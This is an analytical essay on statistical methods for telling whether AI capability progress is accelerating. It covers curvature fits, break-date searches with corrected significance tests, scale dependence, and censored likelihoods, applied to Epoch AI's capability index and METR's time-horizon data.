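A rougher way to see this is to split the period in two and fit a line to each half. Each line has half as many records over half the time, so its slope has 2.8 times the standard error of the full line's slope. The difference between the two slopes has 4 times that standard error. This difference measures the change in slope between the middles of the two halves, which are half a period apart. The change in slope across the whole period is twice as large, so its standard error is about 8 times that of the full line's slope.

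Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of records, so measuring the change in slope as precisely as the slope itself takes about 60 times as many records. A series of 13 would need 780 in the same 21 months.

A longer period improves the estimate of acceleration even more than the estimate of the slope. If records keep arriving at the same pace, doubling the period cuts the standard error of the acceleration, 2c, by 82%.

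### A curve through the 13 reasoning records

The dates and central scores in the September table from Epoch AI give these results for the 13 reasoning records:

| | All 13 records | Without o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the growth rate, points a year per year | +2.6 | +8.2 |
| 95% interval | −2.9 to +8.1 | +1.9 to +14.6 |
| Fitted growth rate at the first record, points a year | 11.8 | 7.7 |
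| Fitted growth rate in June 2026, points a year | 16.4 | 19.8 |

With all 13 records, the best estimate is that progress sped up from about 12 points a year to 16. But the interval is wide, ranging from a slowdown from 17 points a year to 12 at its lower end to a tripling from 7 to 21 at its upper end. A steady rate of 14 points a year is well within it. Allowing for errors in the index would widen the interval further.

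The result depends heavily on o1-mini. Leaving out any one of the other 12 records gives an acceleration between 1.4 and 3.4, but leaving out o1-mini gives 8.2, with an interval that excludes zero. This was hard to see in the straight-line checks, where removing o1-mini only lowered the slope from 14.2 to 13.9. Its leverage on the curve is 0.70, about twice its leverage on the line. The next record, o1, came 96 days later and scored six points higher. That jump makes the series start fast, so the later speed-up looks modest, whereas without o1-mini the series starts with the slower months of early 2025.

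There is no obvious reason to exclude o1-mini, which was the best model in the data when it came out. An analyst who tries 13 deletions also has 13 chances to find a significant result. Still, the apparent lack of acceleration depends on a single model, so anyone who reports the first column should also mention the second.

With 13 records, this test has an 80% chance of a significant result only if the growth rate nearly triples over the period. If the growth rate really is rising by 2.6 points a year every year, the test should have an 80% chance once there are about 20 records, which would be in June 2027 at the recent pace of releases.

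The autumn scores are some evidence of acceleration. Adding Lee's score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and the November score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 to the 13 records gives an estimated acceleration of 5.4 (interval 1.3 to 9.5) if GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, or 3.7 (interval −1.2 to 8.7) if it came out in late October. Neither estimate is reliable, because the scores come from different versions of the index.

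### Four shapes for METR's data

For METR's time horizons, the equivalent question is whether growth is exponential, which appears as a straight line on a log scale, or superexponential, which bends upward because each doubling takes less time than the last.

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a Bayesian model to the individual task results to try to distinguish four trajectories of AI ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve that levels off. Each task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, and also has a random part, because tasks of the same length can be easy or hard for AI. Each AI model's ability follows the trajectory, plus its own deviation from it.

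All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly. The table gives the average predicted dates at which the 50% horizon reaches a working month and 125 years, with 95% intervals. Moss uses 125 years as a possible threshold for AI that can automate coding, following the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Trajectory | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
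| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

Fitting a quadratic instead of a straight line moves the one-month date by ten months and the 125-year date by more than two and a half years. The S-curve gives neither date. The intervals in each row do not include uncertainty about which curve to use, and Moss says they are too narrow even apart from that, because the model treats the human completion times as exactly known.

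The near-equal fit is less informative than it looks. Moss compared the trajectories by a standard measure of how well each one predicts data left out of the fit. If the left-out data were single task results, as is usual, the shape of the trajectory could hardly affect the score, because an AI model's other task results already determine its estimated ability closely, whichever curve is used. A tougher test would leave out all the results of the newest AI models and predict those. Moss's own results also hint at acceleration, since the power law could bend either way and the estimates favoured an upward bend.

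A METR researcher replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly upward-bending power law would fit the whole range best. When Moss added the older models, the four fits remained close, but the data had a visible kink around Claude 3.5 Sonnet that no single smooth curve followed well. The kink suggests that the trend changed at one date, which needs a different test.

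Another reply, from a statistician who works with METR and had built a similar Bayesian model, pointed out that METR relies on estimated human times for most of its longest tasks, a problem critics rarely discuss. METR published the same concern in January 2026, saying that the apparent acceleration in 2025 could be wrong if the estimates for long tasks are systematically off. For example, suppose the true doubling time is four months, or three doublings a year. If the estimates went from accurate to twice the true times as the frontier moved into longer tasks over one year, METR would measure four doublings that year.

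Most of the discussion under the post was about a different claim, that METR's horizons for 80% success are about ten times too long. METR's staff disputed this, and the statistician's own model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The disagreement affects estimates of what current models can do, but it matters little for curvature because, as Moss notes, shortening the horizons would shift the whole trend down without changing its slope.

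Forecasts that assume superexponential growth are very sensitive to how sharply the growth accelerates. METR cites the AI Futures Project's model, in which one parameter sets how quickly the doublings speed up. Changing that parameter moves the predicted arrival of an AI that can automate coding from 2028 to 2050, and METR says there is little data on what the parameter should be.

### Why hyperbolic fits are unstable

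The most dramatic kind of acceleration is a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date t₀:

y = a + B / (t₀ − t)

Its growth rate is B / (t₀ − t)², and its acceleration is 2B / (t₀ − t)³. Dividing one by the other gives the time left until the curve becomes infinite:

t₀ − t = 2 × growth rate / acceleration

The estimated date therefore depends on dividing by the acceleration, the least certain quantity in the fit. In the middle of the reasoning series, around September 2025, the quadratic has a growth rate of 14.4 points a year and an acceleration of 2.6. The formula gives 11 years, so the index would become infinite in 2036. The upper end of the interval for the acceleration puts the date in 2029. As the acceleration approaches zero, the date gets later without limit, and if the acceleration is negative, there is no such date. The 95% interval for the date therefore runs from 2029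 to never. Removing o1-mini alone moves the best estimate from 2036 to the end of 2028.

Least squares can't reliably pick out one hyperbola, because hyperbolas with very different parameters are nearly the same over the dates with data. A curve that becomes infinite 11 years after the middle of the series and one that takes 22 years differ by less than half a point at every record. Yet B is about four times larger in the 22-year curve, and the constant a drops from about −7 to −160 to compensate.

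Moss also fitted a trajectory with a finite end date to METR's data, and the estimated date hardly moved from the prior. Anyone who reports a singularity date from such a fit should therefore also state the prior.

### Eight curves on four metrics

Epoch AI's April 2026 report compared curves by how well they predicted later models' results, a more demanding test than fitting past results. It covered ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

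Besides the straight line, the candidates were a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, a hyperbola and a line with a slowly growing logarithmic term. The last two were a line that could bend at one date and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models.

The test used an expanding window:

1. Take only the data up to an early cut-off date, such as June 2024 for ECI.
2. Fit each curve to those data.
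3. Predict the later data and record the errors.
4. Add the next observation to the fitted data and repeat.

Epoch AI chose in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after the data cut-off. This penalises curves that fit the past closely but extrapolate badly. A hyperbola, for example, can produce a huge error if the date at which it goes to infinity falls shortly after the cut-off.

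| Metric | First cut-off | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | June 2024 | acceleration |
| METR time horizon | January 2024 | acceleration |
| Mathematics index | September 2024 | acceleration |
| WeirdML index | January 2025 | one straight line predicted best |

On the first three metrics, the pair of separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started above the older trend and improved two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves also did well on each metric, so Epoch AI says it cannot estimate the growth rate precisely.

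The result is good evidence that progress on these three metrics since 2023 did not follow one straight line, but much weaker evidence that progress is still speeding up. Two straight lines describe a single increase in pace followed by a steady rate, so extending them would give a forecast of no further acceleration. Extending a quadratic fitted to the same history would give a forecast of continued acceleration.

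The pair of lines also had an advantage over a real forecaster in 2024, because Epoch AI decided to separate the reasoning models after seeing how well they did. The five smooth curves could only bend upwards, so the comparison could not have detected a gradual slowdown.

Epoch AI checked its ranking of curves by repeating the comparison with single models or blocks of days removed. It counted a curve among the best-performing if that curve beat the top-ranked one in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test. The 5% is not a significance level, because removing one model at a time leaves the rest of the history unchanged and so can't show how often a steady trend would produce the same ranking by chance.

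WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change. Epoch AI also suggests that WeirdML differs from the other three metrics because it gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. The other three consist largely of programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. The speed-up may be real but concentrated in such tasks.

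### The shape depends on the scale

All of these tests take the vertical axis as given. That is a serious weakness, because stretching the axis can bend any rising line and straighten any rising curve. If a capability y rises over time and g(y) is the same capability on a new scale, then

new acceleration = g′ × old acceleration + g″ × (old growth rate)²

where g′ is the size of a point of y on the new scale, and g″ is how fast that size changes. The second term can create an acceleration where there was none, or cancel one that was there.

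A modest stretch of the ECI scale would cancel the estimated acceleration in the reasoning records. An acceleration of 2.6 at a growth rate of 14.4 disappears if each ECI point is worth about 1.3% less than the one before. Over the 26 points from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, that makes a point at the top worth 28% less than one at the bottom. The ECI scale is probably not accurate enough to rule this out.

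The choice between hours and doublings has a much larger effect, as a dispute over METR's data shows. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to 15 of METR's records and found that growth had stopped speeding up on 6 June 2025. They measured both growth and errors in raw time, not in doublings. A fit in raw time can be wrong by a factor of a hundred for GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds, and add almost nothing to the total error, so the latest few models determine the curve. Measured in doublings, the same S-curve slows down from the start, and its doubling time has already doubled by the date when growth in hours peaks.

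New data soon contradicted this curve. An S-curve is at half its ceiling when its growth peaks. METR's best horizon at that point, in June 2025, was under two hours, so the ceiling was about three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the data and had a horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached twelve. Ge and colleagues meant the curve to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to be a firm forecast itself. They also describe how a series of technologies that each level off can look exponential until the last one levels off.

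Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues against reading curvature from either ECI or METR's horizons. Measured in hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 was a larger advance than all of AI history up to Claude Opus 4.5, which few people would accept. A logarithmic scale avoids this, and Lewis offers a reason to prefer it: the time a person needs seems to grow exponentially with a task's difficulty. But this is a judgement about what capability means, and the scores can't confirm it.

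ECI has a similar problem. Epoch AI says its scale is linear, so a ten-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it, and a change of slope indicates faster or slower progress. Lewis replies that the scale is linear only by assumption. The size of a point depends on the S-shaped curve that converts scores into capability, and the method assumes the same basic shape for every benchmark, although other shapes fit the scores about as well. Lewis concedes that swapping one common shape for another leaves the broad trend much the same.

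The more worrying possibility is that the tests changed along with the models. Developers began releasing reasoning models in 2024, just as many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared. Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's suite similarly combines two kinds of task, very short software actions and longer tasks. If the longer tasks also separate models more sharply, steady progress would appear to speed up as the best models reached them. ECI and METR could then both show an acceleration in 2024 because of the same distortion. Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive, since newer benchmarks could be sharper even if the index is accurate and the acceleration is real.

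Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the assumption in METR's scale that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. They estimated the shape of this relationship from the data and found that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates predicted held-out task results better than the linear version on all 12 measures they used.

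This has little effect on the shape of METR's trend. Nguyen and Fithian plotted the AI models' estimated abilities instead of their horizons, and after a simple rescaling the points matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore track ability better than it tracks human time, at least for models with horizons between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model does not test Lewis's suggestion, because it assumes that ability matters equally on short and long tasks. They also warn that the current relationship may not hold for longer tasks.

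The best reply to the objection about scale is to choose the scale before looking at the trend. An analyst who has committed to ECI points or log horizons can't pick the axis that gives the desired bend. Whether progress in log horizon has sped up since 2024 then has a definite answer, even if nobody can say whether log horizon is the true measure of capability. The set of benchmarks should also be held constant, since ECI keeps adding new ones. A useful check would be to recalculate the index from the same benchmarks throughout and see whether the bend remains, though the scores would be noisier with fewer benchmarks.

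Tying the scale to outcomes gives its units a meaning of their own. Lewis considers economic measures such as revenue, productivity and employment the least bad option, because people already know why they care about them. However, these measures respond slowly and depend on much besides capability. Pass-or-fail measures can also hide progress entirely. Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on ECI, both fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee on its own work tasks. On such a measure, years of steady improvement look like no progress until a model passes, and then like a sudden jump. A test for acceleration needs an outcome that changes by degrees, such as the hours of staff time a model saves.

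## Testing for a sudden change of pace

A quadratic spreads a change of pace over the whole period. But if developers found a better way to train models in 2024, the growth rate might have changed within a few months, as the kink in METR's data around Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggests. The simplest model of such a change is the hinge described earlier, in which two straight lines meet at a break date τ. For a given τ, this is an ordinary least-squares fit. If τ is unknown, a computer tries many dates and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals.

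### Epoch AI's 17 records

In its first acceleration analysis, Epoch AI fitted a hinge to the 17 ECI records from December 2021 to November 2025. It tried 5,000 break dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the release dates. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. A single straight line through the same records rises by 10.9 points a year.

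The two lines of a hinge have to be fitted together. Epoch AI at first fitted them separately and then shifted the second line to meet the first, which gives a worse overall fit. Correcting this moved the break by one day and changed the slopes by about 0.1.

The search leaves out the earliest and latest dates because a break near either end would depend on one or two records. Dropping the four records from before GPT-4 causes almost the same problem. The slope of the best-fitting hinge then rises from less than 2 points a year before the break to 16 after it, because the "before" period contains little except the quiet year after GPT-4. Epoch AI says its conclusions don't change substantially without the pre-2023 data. The fit does still show an acceleration without that data, but the size of the acceleration changes.

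### Why searching makes ordinary tests too generous

A hinge always fits at least as well as a straight line, so the question is whether it fits better by more than chance would explain. For n records, the usual measure is

F = (RSS of the line − RSS of the hinge) / (RSS of the hinge / (n − 3))

where RSS is the sum of squared residuals. It is 236.8 for the line and 138.1 for the hinge, so F is 98.7 / (138.1 / 14), or 10.0. If someone had named 8 April 2024 before seeing the scores, any F above 4.6 would be significant at the 5% level, and a value of 10.0 would have a p-value of 0.007.

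The break date was chosen after the fact, by searching 5,000 candidate dates for the one with the largest F, and the largest of many values is often high by chance. Neighbouring dates give nearly the same fit, so the search amounts to far fewer than 5,000 independent tests, but it still inflates the largest F substantially.

*Searching for a Break in GNP* (Christiano, 1988) showed how misleading it can be to search for a break and then apply an ordinary test. Economists had proposed several dates when US output growth might have changed after the Second World War. Using the ordinary 5% cut-off of 3.1 for the F statistic, Christiano found significant breaks at five different dates. He then generated 1,000 artificial histories with no break and searched each one for its largest F, which gave a correct cut-off of 10.2. The largest F in the real data was 6.14, and more than 40% of the artificial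 histories had one at least that large. Part of the increase in the cut-off arose because output in one quarter depends on output in earlier quarters, which raised the cut-off to 5.5 even for a fixed date in the middle of the period.

*Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives general cut-offs for large samples, based on 100,000 simulations. For a change in one coefficient, the ordinary 5% cut-off is 3.84. It rises to 5.65 even when the date of the change is chosen from only the middle tenth of the data, and to 9.11 when it is chosen from the middle 80%.

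These figures are only a guide for a trend line. As *Testing for Structural Change in Conditional Models* points out, the standard theory assumes that the explanatory variable behaves in the same way throughout the period, and a release date only ever increases. One solution is to keep the real dates and simulate everything else. Hansen (2015), in *Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold*, does this for hinges:

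1. Fit a single straight line and keep its residuals.
2. Multiply each residual by a random number from a standard normal distribution. This produces artificial data with no break.
3. Search the artificial data for the best hinge and calculate F.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of artificial F values that are at least as large as the real one.

Hansen applied the method to 218 years of US data to see whether economic growth slows when government debt passes some level. The best hinge was at a debt of 44% of GDP, with a test statistic of 5.66. That would have been significant at the 10% level if the threshold had been fixed in advance, since the ordinary cut-off is 2.7. Because Hansen had searched for the threshold, the cut-off rose to 7.1 and the result was not significant, with a p-value of 0.15.

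Another solution needs no simulation. Davies developed an upper limit for the p-value after a search, and Davies (2002), in *Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative*, extended it to linear models in which the scatter is unknown. For a hinge it takes the form

corrected p-value ≤ ordinary p-value + (L/π) × (1 + F/ν)^(−(ν − 1)/2)

Here ν is n − 3, and L measures how much the shape of the hinge changes as the break moves from the first candidate date to the last. With only one candidate date, L is zero and the correction disappears. For the 17 ECI records, L is about 3.7:

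corrected p-value ≤ 0.007 + 1.17 × 0.030 ≈ 0.042

The 5% cut-off is about 9.4, so the hinge, with an F of 10.0, only just passes. The statistics program R has a ready-made version of the test called davies.test. According to RDocumentation, for one way of specifying the model, the function uses an approximation that gives smaller p-values in small samples. With 17 records, this could easily change whether a result passes at 5%.

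| Test | Ordinary 5% cut-off | 5% cut-off after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Andrews, one coefficient, large sample, middle 80% | 3.8 | 9.1 |
| Christiano, US output | 3.1 | 10.2 |
| Hinge, 17 ECI records | 4.6 | 9.4 |

The corrected p-value of 0.042 is still somewhat too low. The calculation treats every record as equally noisy, but the scores from 2021 and 2022 are much less certain than the later ones. It also makes no allowance for shapes other than the hinge that analysts might have tried.

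### AIC, BIC and a small-sample correction

Epoch AI compared the line and the hinge with two standard criteria instead of an F test. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) both add a penalty for complexity to a measure of poor fit, so lower values are better:

AIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + k × ln n

Here k is the number of quantities estimated from the data. Epoch AI counted two for the line and four for the hinge, including the break date. With 17 records, each extra quantity adds a penalty of 2 points to AIC and 2.8 to BIC.

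| | Line | Hinge | Difference | Strength of evidence for the hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 48.8 | 43.6 | 5.2 | 13.5 to 1 |
| BIC | 50.4 | 47.0 | 3.4 | 5.7 to 1 |

The last column is e raised to half the unrounded difference. For BIC, this approximates a Bayes factor, the number by which the data should multiply the prior odds. Someone who initially put the probability of a break at 20% would raise it to about 59%.

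AIC is derived for large samples and penalises complexity too little in small ones. The usual correction is

corrected AIC = AIC + 2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1)

The correction adds 0.9 to the line's score and 3.3 to the hinge's, which cuts the difference from 5.2 to 2.7 and the evidence ratio from 13.5 to about 4. In the theory behind the correction, the residual variance is also an estimated parameter, so k is three for the line and five for the hinge, and the evidence ratio falls to only about 2.

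Even the corrected version treats the break date as an ordinary quantity and makes no allowance for the search. Each criterion is equivalent to choosing the hinge whenever F exceeds a certain value. The table gives that value for 17 records with the ECI release dates, along with Davies's upper limit on the false positive rate if the true trend is straight, which does allow for the search.

| Rule for choosing the hinge | F must exceed | False positive rate, at most |
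|---|---|---|
| Lower AIC | 3.7 | 33% |
| Lower BIC | 5.5 | 17% |
| Lower corrected AIC | 6.5 | 12% |
| Lower corrected AIC, counting the variance | 7.9 | 8% |
| F test with the searched cut-off | 9.4 | 5% |

These rates count bends in both directions, so about half of the false positives would be accelerations. A lower AIC alone is weak evidence of a bend, since it could occur in up to a third of series without one. The ECI hinge passes every rule in the table, which is better evidence than the evidence ratio of 13.5 alone.

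Epoch AI also resampled the 17 records 2,000 times. The hinge had the lower AIC in 90% of the resamples and the lower BIC in about 80%. Like the deletion trials in Epoch AI's April report, resampling shows how much the result depends on particular records, but not how often a straight trend would produce a similar bend by chance. Each resample contains only about 11 different records on average, but AIC and BIC are calculated as if there were 17. This treats repeated records as extra evidence, which favours the more complicated model.

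### How well the data fix the date

Epoch AI's 90% intervals come from resampling the models and picking the records again each time:

| | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate before the break, points a year | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Growth rate after the break, points a year | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85 times | 1.3 to 3.1 times |
| Break date | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

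The interval for the speed-up excludes 1, but this isn't a test for acceleration. In each resample, the search picks the date that makes the hinge fit best, usually one where the two slopes clearly differ. Speed-ups close to 1 are therefore rare even when the true trend is straight.

The date of the break is much less certain than "8 April 2024" suggests. Moving it to any date between the releases of Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Gemini 1.5 Pro in May raises the sum of squared residuals by less than 3%. Another way to get an interval is to keep every date whose fit is not significantly worse than the best fit. At the 90% level, this interval runs from about September 2023 to November 2024. Unlike Epoch AI's interval, it includes the release of o1-preview in September 2024, so the ECI data alone are not enough to tell whether the change came before reasoning models.

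METR's time horizons give a similar picture with a later date. Epoch AI found a speed-up of 40% in October 2024. The 15 records in its data give these results:

| | ECI | METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Best break date | April 2024 | October 2024 |
| Pace before the break | 8.3 points a year | doubling every 6.6 months |
| Pace after the break | 15.5 points a year | doubling every 4.6 months |
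| F, with the 5% cut-off after the search | 10.0 (9.4) | about 10.3 (8.7) |
| Corrected p-value | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Evidence ratio from AIC, then from corrected AIC | 13.5, then 4 | 14, then 3 |
| Break dates that fit about equally well | September 2023 to November 2024 | February 2024 to May 2025 |

Both series narrowly pass the corrected test, and their ranges of plausible dates for the change overlap for most of 2024. The p-values should not be multiplied together, because many of the same models appear in both series and the change in tests that Lewis describes could have altered the slope of both.

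An online analysis of METR's records checked the date another way, by removing a random 20% of the records, fitting the hinge to the rest and repeating this a few thousand times. The median break date was late April 2024, and half of the dates fell between late February and early May. The middle 90% ran from the start of 2023 to mid-May 2024.

This spread, which is narrow apart from a long tail of early dates, understates the uncertainty in the break date because any two refits share most of their records. When an estimate varies smoothly with the data, refits that each leave out a fifth of the records show only about half of the real spread. A break date can instead stay almost still and then jump when one influential record is removed, so doubling the spread is only a rough correction. Epoch AI's date for the break in METR's series, October 2024, is well outside the middle 90% of the refits.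 The two analyses probably used different versions of the horizons. If so, revising the data moved the break by more than leaving out records did.

### A jump in level or a change of slope

A hinge rules out one kind of change by construction. Its two lines must meet, so it can't describe a sudden gain or loss followed by growth at the old pace. A more general break allows both kinds of change:

y = a + bt + j × [1 if t ≥ τ, otherwise 0] + d × max(0, t − τ)

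Here j is the jump in level and d is the change of slope. In a hinge model, j is zero. Setting d to zero instead gives two parallel lines. Hansen's method assumes that the lines meet, and Hansen knew of no way to test that assumption. Econometricians later developed a test and applied it to long-run US data on growth and debt similar to Hansen's. They rejected the hinge in favour of a jump.

A jump also fits the 17 ECI records better than a hinge does. In the last two rows of this table, the break falls between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024.

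| Trend | Quantities estimated | Slope before | Slope after | AIC | Corrected AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 48.8 | 49.6 |
| Hinge, April 2024 | 4 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 43.6 | 46.9 |
| Parallel lines | 4 | 15.7 | 15.7 | 36.1 | 39.4 |
| Separate lines | 5 | 14.6 | 16.0 | 37.8 | 43.2 |

The second parallel line is 16 points below where the first would be if it continued. A series of records can't fall, so the drop represents a pause. At 15.7 points a year, 16 points is about one year of progress, and GPT-4's record did stand for almost a year. On this reading, the frontier advanced at the same pace before GPT-4 as it has since early 2024, and 2023 was the exception. The hinge averages the fast early period and the quiet year together, which gives 8.3 points a year.

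The parallel lines have the same number of estimated quantities as the hinge, and the difference in AIC gives an evidence ratio of about 40 to 1 in their favour. That ratio overstates the case, because the long gap after GPT-4 is obvious on a chart and suggests this shape. The early slope is also uncertain. The first five records are GPT-4 and four others from a period of 97 days, and a line fitted to them alone has a slope with a 95% interval of 1 to 28 points a year. The data therefore don't establish that progress was as fast in 2022 as it was later, but they do show that a hinge is not the only reasonable explanation for the poor fit of a single line.

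The choice of model makes little difference to a forecast from ECI. The growth rate after the break is 15.5 points a year with the hinge, 15.7 with parallel lines and 16.0 with separate lines. But whether this is faster than the old normal pace depends on the model.

In METR's series, a trend that speeds up in October 2024 (a hinge) fits almost exactly as well as a steady doubling time of 6.5 months with one jump, which multiplies the horizon by about 1.5 just before o3, in April 2025. Their AIC values differ by only 0.6. But horizons now grow about sixfold a year under the hinge and less than fourfold under the steady trend with a jump. For February 2026, the hinge predicts a horizon of about five hours and the jump about four. Claude Opus 4.6 came out that month with a horizon of about 12 hours. This favours the faster trend, but only weakly, because METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 on the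 newer set of tasks and the interval around its score is very wide.

The best way to tell a jump from a change of slope is to wait for more records. After a jump, the gap between the new records and the old trend line stays constant, whereas after a change of slope it keeps growing. With one record every couple of months, the difference can take a year or more to stand out from the scatter.

### How good is a hinge as an alarm?

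An analyst looking for a future acceleration can't wait that long. Ho and colleagues used simulations to test how quickly a hinge would reveal one. They generated data in these steps:

1. Give each model a true capability that rises by about 0.55 units a year, the rate they had found for real frontier models, plus random noise. In one example there are 600 models spread over ten years.
2. At a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, multiply the growth rate by a fixed factor for all or some of the models.
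3. Create 30 benchmarks whose difficulty rises at the original rate throughout.
4. Test each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and discard scores that are too close to 0% or 100%.
5. Estimate the capabilities from the remaining scores, as for a real index, and fit a hinge to the frontier models.

An acceleration counted as detected if the slope after the estimated break exceeded the slope before it by more than a set factor. With moderate noise, a doubling of the pace was detected within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise had by far the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection also took longer if only a quarter of the models sped up, but the size of the acceleration made little difference.

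Two to three months is remarkably fast, because real reasoning records have arrived 53 days apart on average, leaving time for only one or two new ones. The simulated frontier is more crowded than the real one. In the example, noise of 0.05 units equals about a month of progress, so most of the 60 models released each year are close to the frontier. In the real data for 2025, fewer than half of the models beat the standing ECI record or came within five points of it, or about four months of progress.

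The price of such a quick alarm is a high false positive rate. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, they still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Bayes' rule gives the value of one alarm:

odds after the alarm = odds before × (chance of an alarm if progress sped up) / (chance of an alarm if it did not)

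The true positive rate can't exceed 1, so at the average false positive rate of 0.38, an alarm multiplies the odds of an acceleration by at most 1/0.38, or about 2.6. Someone who thought an acceleration had a 20% chance should raise that to no more than 40%. In the best conditions, an alarm could multiply the odds by as much as 7, and in the worst by less than 2. Ho and colleagues similarly recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations that need further investigation.

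Some details of the simulations are unclear. The main text describes accelerations of 2, 4 and 8 times, while Appendix D lists 2.5 and 5. The paper also refers readers to that appendix for a detailed analysis of false positives, but the appendix doesn't contain one. The printed formula for capability adds noise only before the break. This may be a slip, but if the simulations worked that way, the faster trend would have been unrealistically easy to detect.

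Ho and colleagues also ran the procedure on real data and found that the growth rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, with a break in April 2024. This 1.95-fold speed-up was just short of their threshold of 2, so under their rule it did not count as a detected acceleration. A second slope about 2% steeper would have met the threshold. Such a sharp cut-off loses information, because speed-ups of 1.95 and 2.05 are almost equally strong evidence.

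The threshold is also not based on a chosen error rate. An analyst could instead simulate steady progress many times, with realistic numbers of models and amounts of noise, and set the threshold at the speed-up that only 5% of the runs exceed. The simulation should include every planned check, because repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. In the textbook case, ten evenly spaced checks of a growing data set, each at the 5% level, produce at least one false positive about 19% of the time. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and suggest borrowing from sequential testing, the branch of statistics that deals with repeated checks. A better-calibrated alarm would be more trustworthy but would take longer to go off, because there are so few new records.

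## Using the models that set no record

Few new models set records. Epoch AI's September 2026 table has 230 models, of which 13 determine the growth rate for reasoning models. Some of the others also contain information about the frontier.

Repeated releases show the size of the measurement error. Google DeepMind released three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro within 66 days in 2025, and they scored 144.6, 143.0 and 145.8. The standard deviation of these scores is 1.4 points, close to the 1.3-point error that the published intervals imply for that year's records. Only the first version set a record, so the frontier series omits the other two scores.

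Strong models that miss a record also provide evidence about the frontier. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both fell about a point short of Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, which is evidence that the frontier had not moved far in those weeks. A small model's failure to set a record doesn't provide this evidence, so the many small models released during GPT-4's long lead tell us little about the frontier.

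### Counting a miss as a score below the record

Sports statisticians have a method for this. Significance's *When might we see a marathon world record of less than two hours* explains and applies a model that Richard Smith published in 1988. Each attempt has a true trend value, a + bt, plus a random deviation. An attempt that sets a record enters the calculation with its exact score. Any other attempt enters only as a score somewhere below the standing record, which statisticians call a censored observation:

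likelihood = product over records of f(yᵢ − a − btᵢ) × product over non-records of F(rᵢ − a − btᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the score, rᵢ is the record standing at the time, f is the probability density of the deviations and F is the chance of a deviation below a given value. The best estimates of a and b maximize the likelihood. The main assumption is that every release is a genuine attempt at the record, with independent deviations of the same typical size around one trend. Franke and colleagues studied the same model of steady improvement.

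A made-up series of five releases shows what difference the misses make.

| Release | Month | Score | Record before it | Enters the likelihood as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 150 | none | 150 |
| B | 3 | 149 | 150 | below 150 |
| C | 6 | 158 | 150 | 158 |
| D | 9 | 156 | 158 | below 158 |
| E | 12 | 157 | 158 | below 158 |

Suppose the deviations are normally distributed with a known standard deviation of 2 points. The standard errors below ignore any bias from selecting records.

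| Method | Slope, points a year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Line through the two records | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Censored likelihood | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Least squares on all five scores | 8.4 | 2.5 |

The line through the records reaches 166 at month 12. If that were the true trend, E would have had about a 0.003% chance of scoring below 158. On the censored line, which reaches 157.3, the chance is 64%. The likelihood is therefore higher for a slower trend that C beat by chance.

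The censored slope depends somewhat on the assumed spread. It is 8.5 with a standard deviation of 1 point and 6.0 with a standard deviation of 3. It depends far more on whether D and E were real attempts at a record. If they were cheap models with no chance of setting one, they should be left out, and the slope returns to exactly 16.

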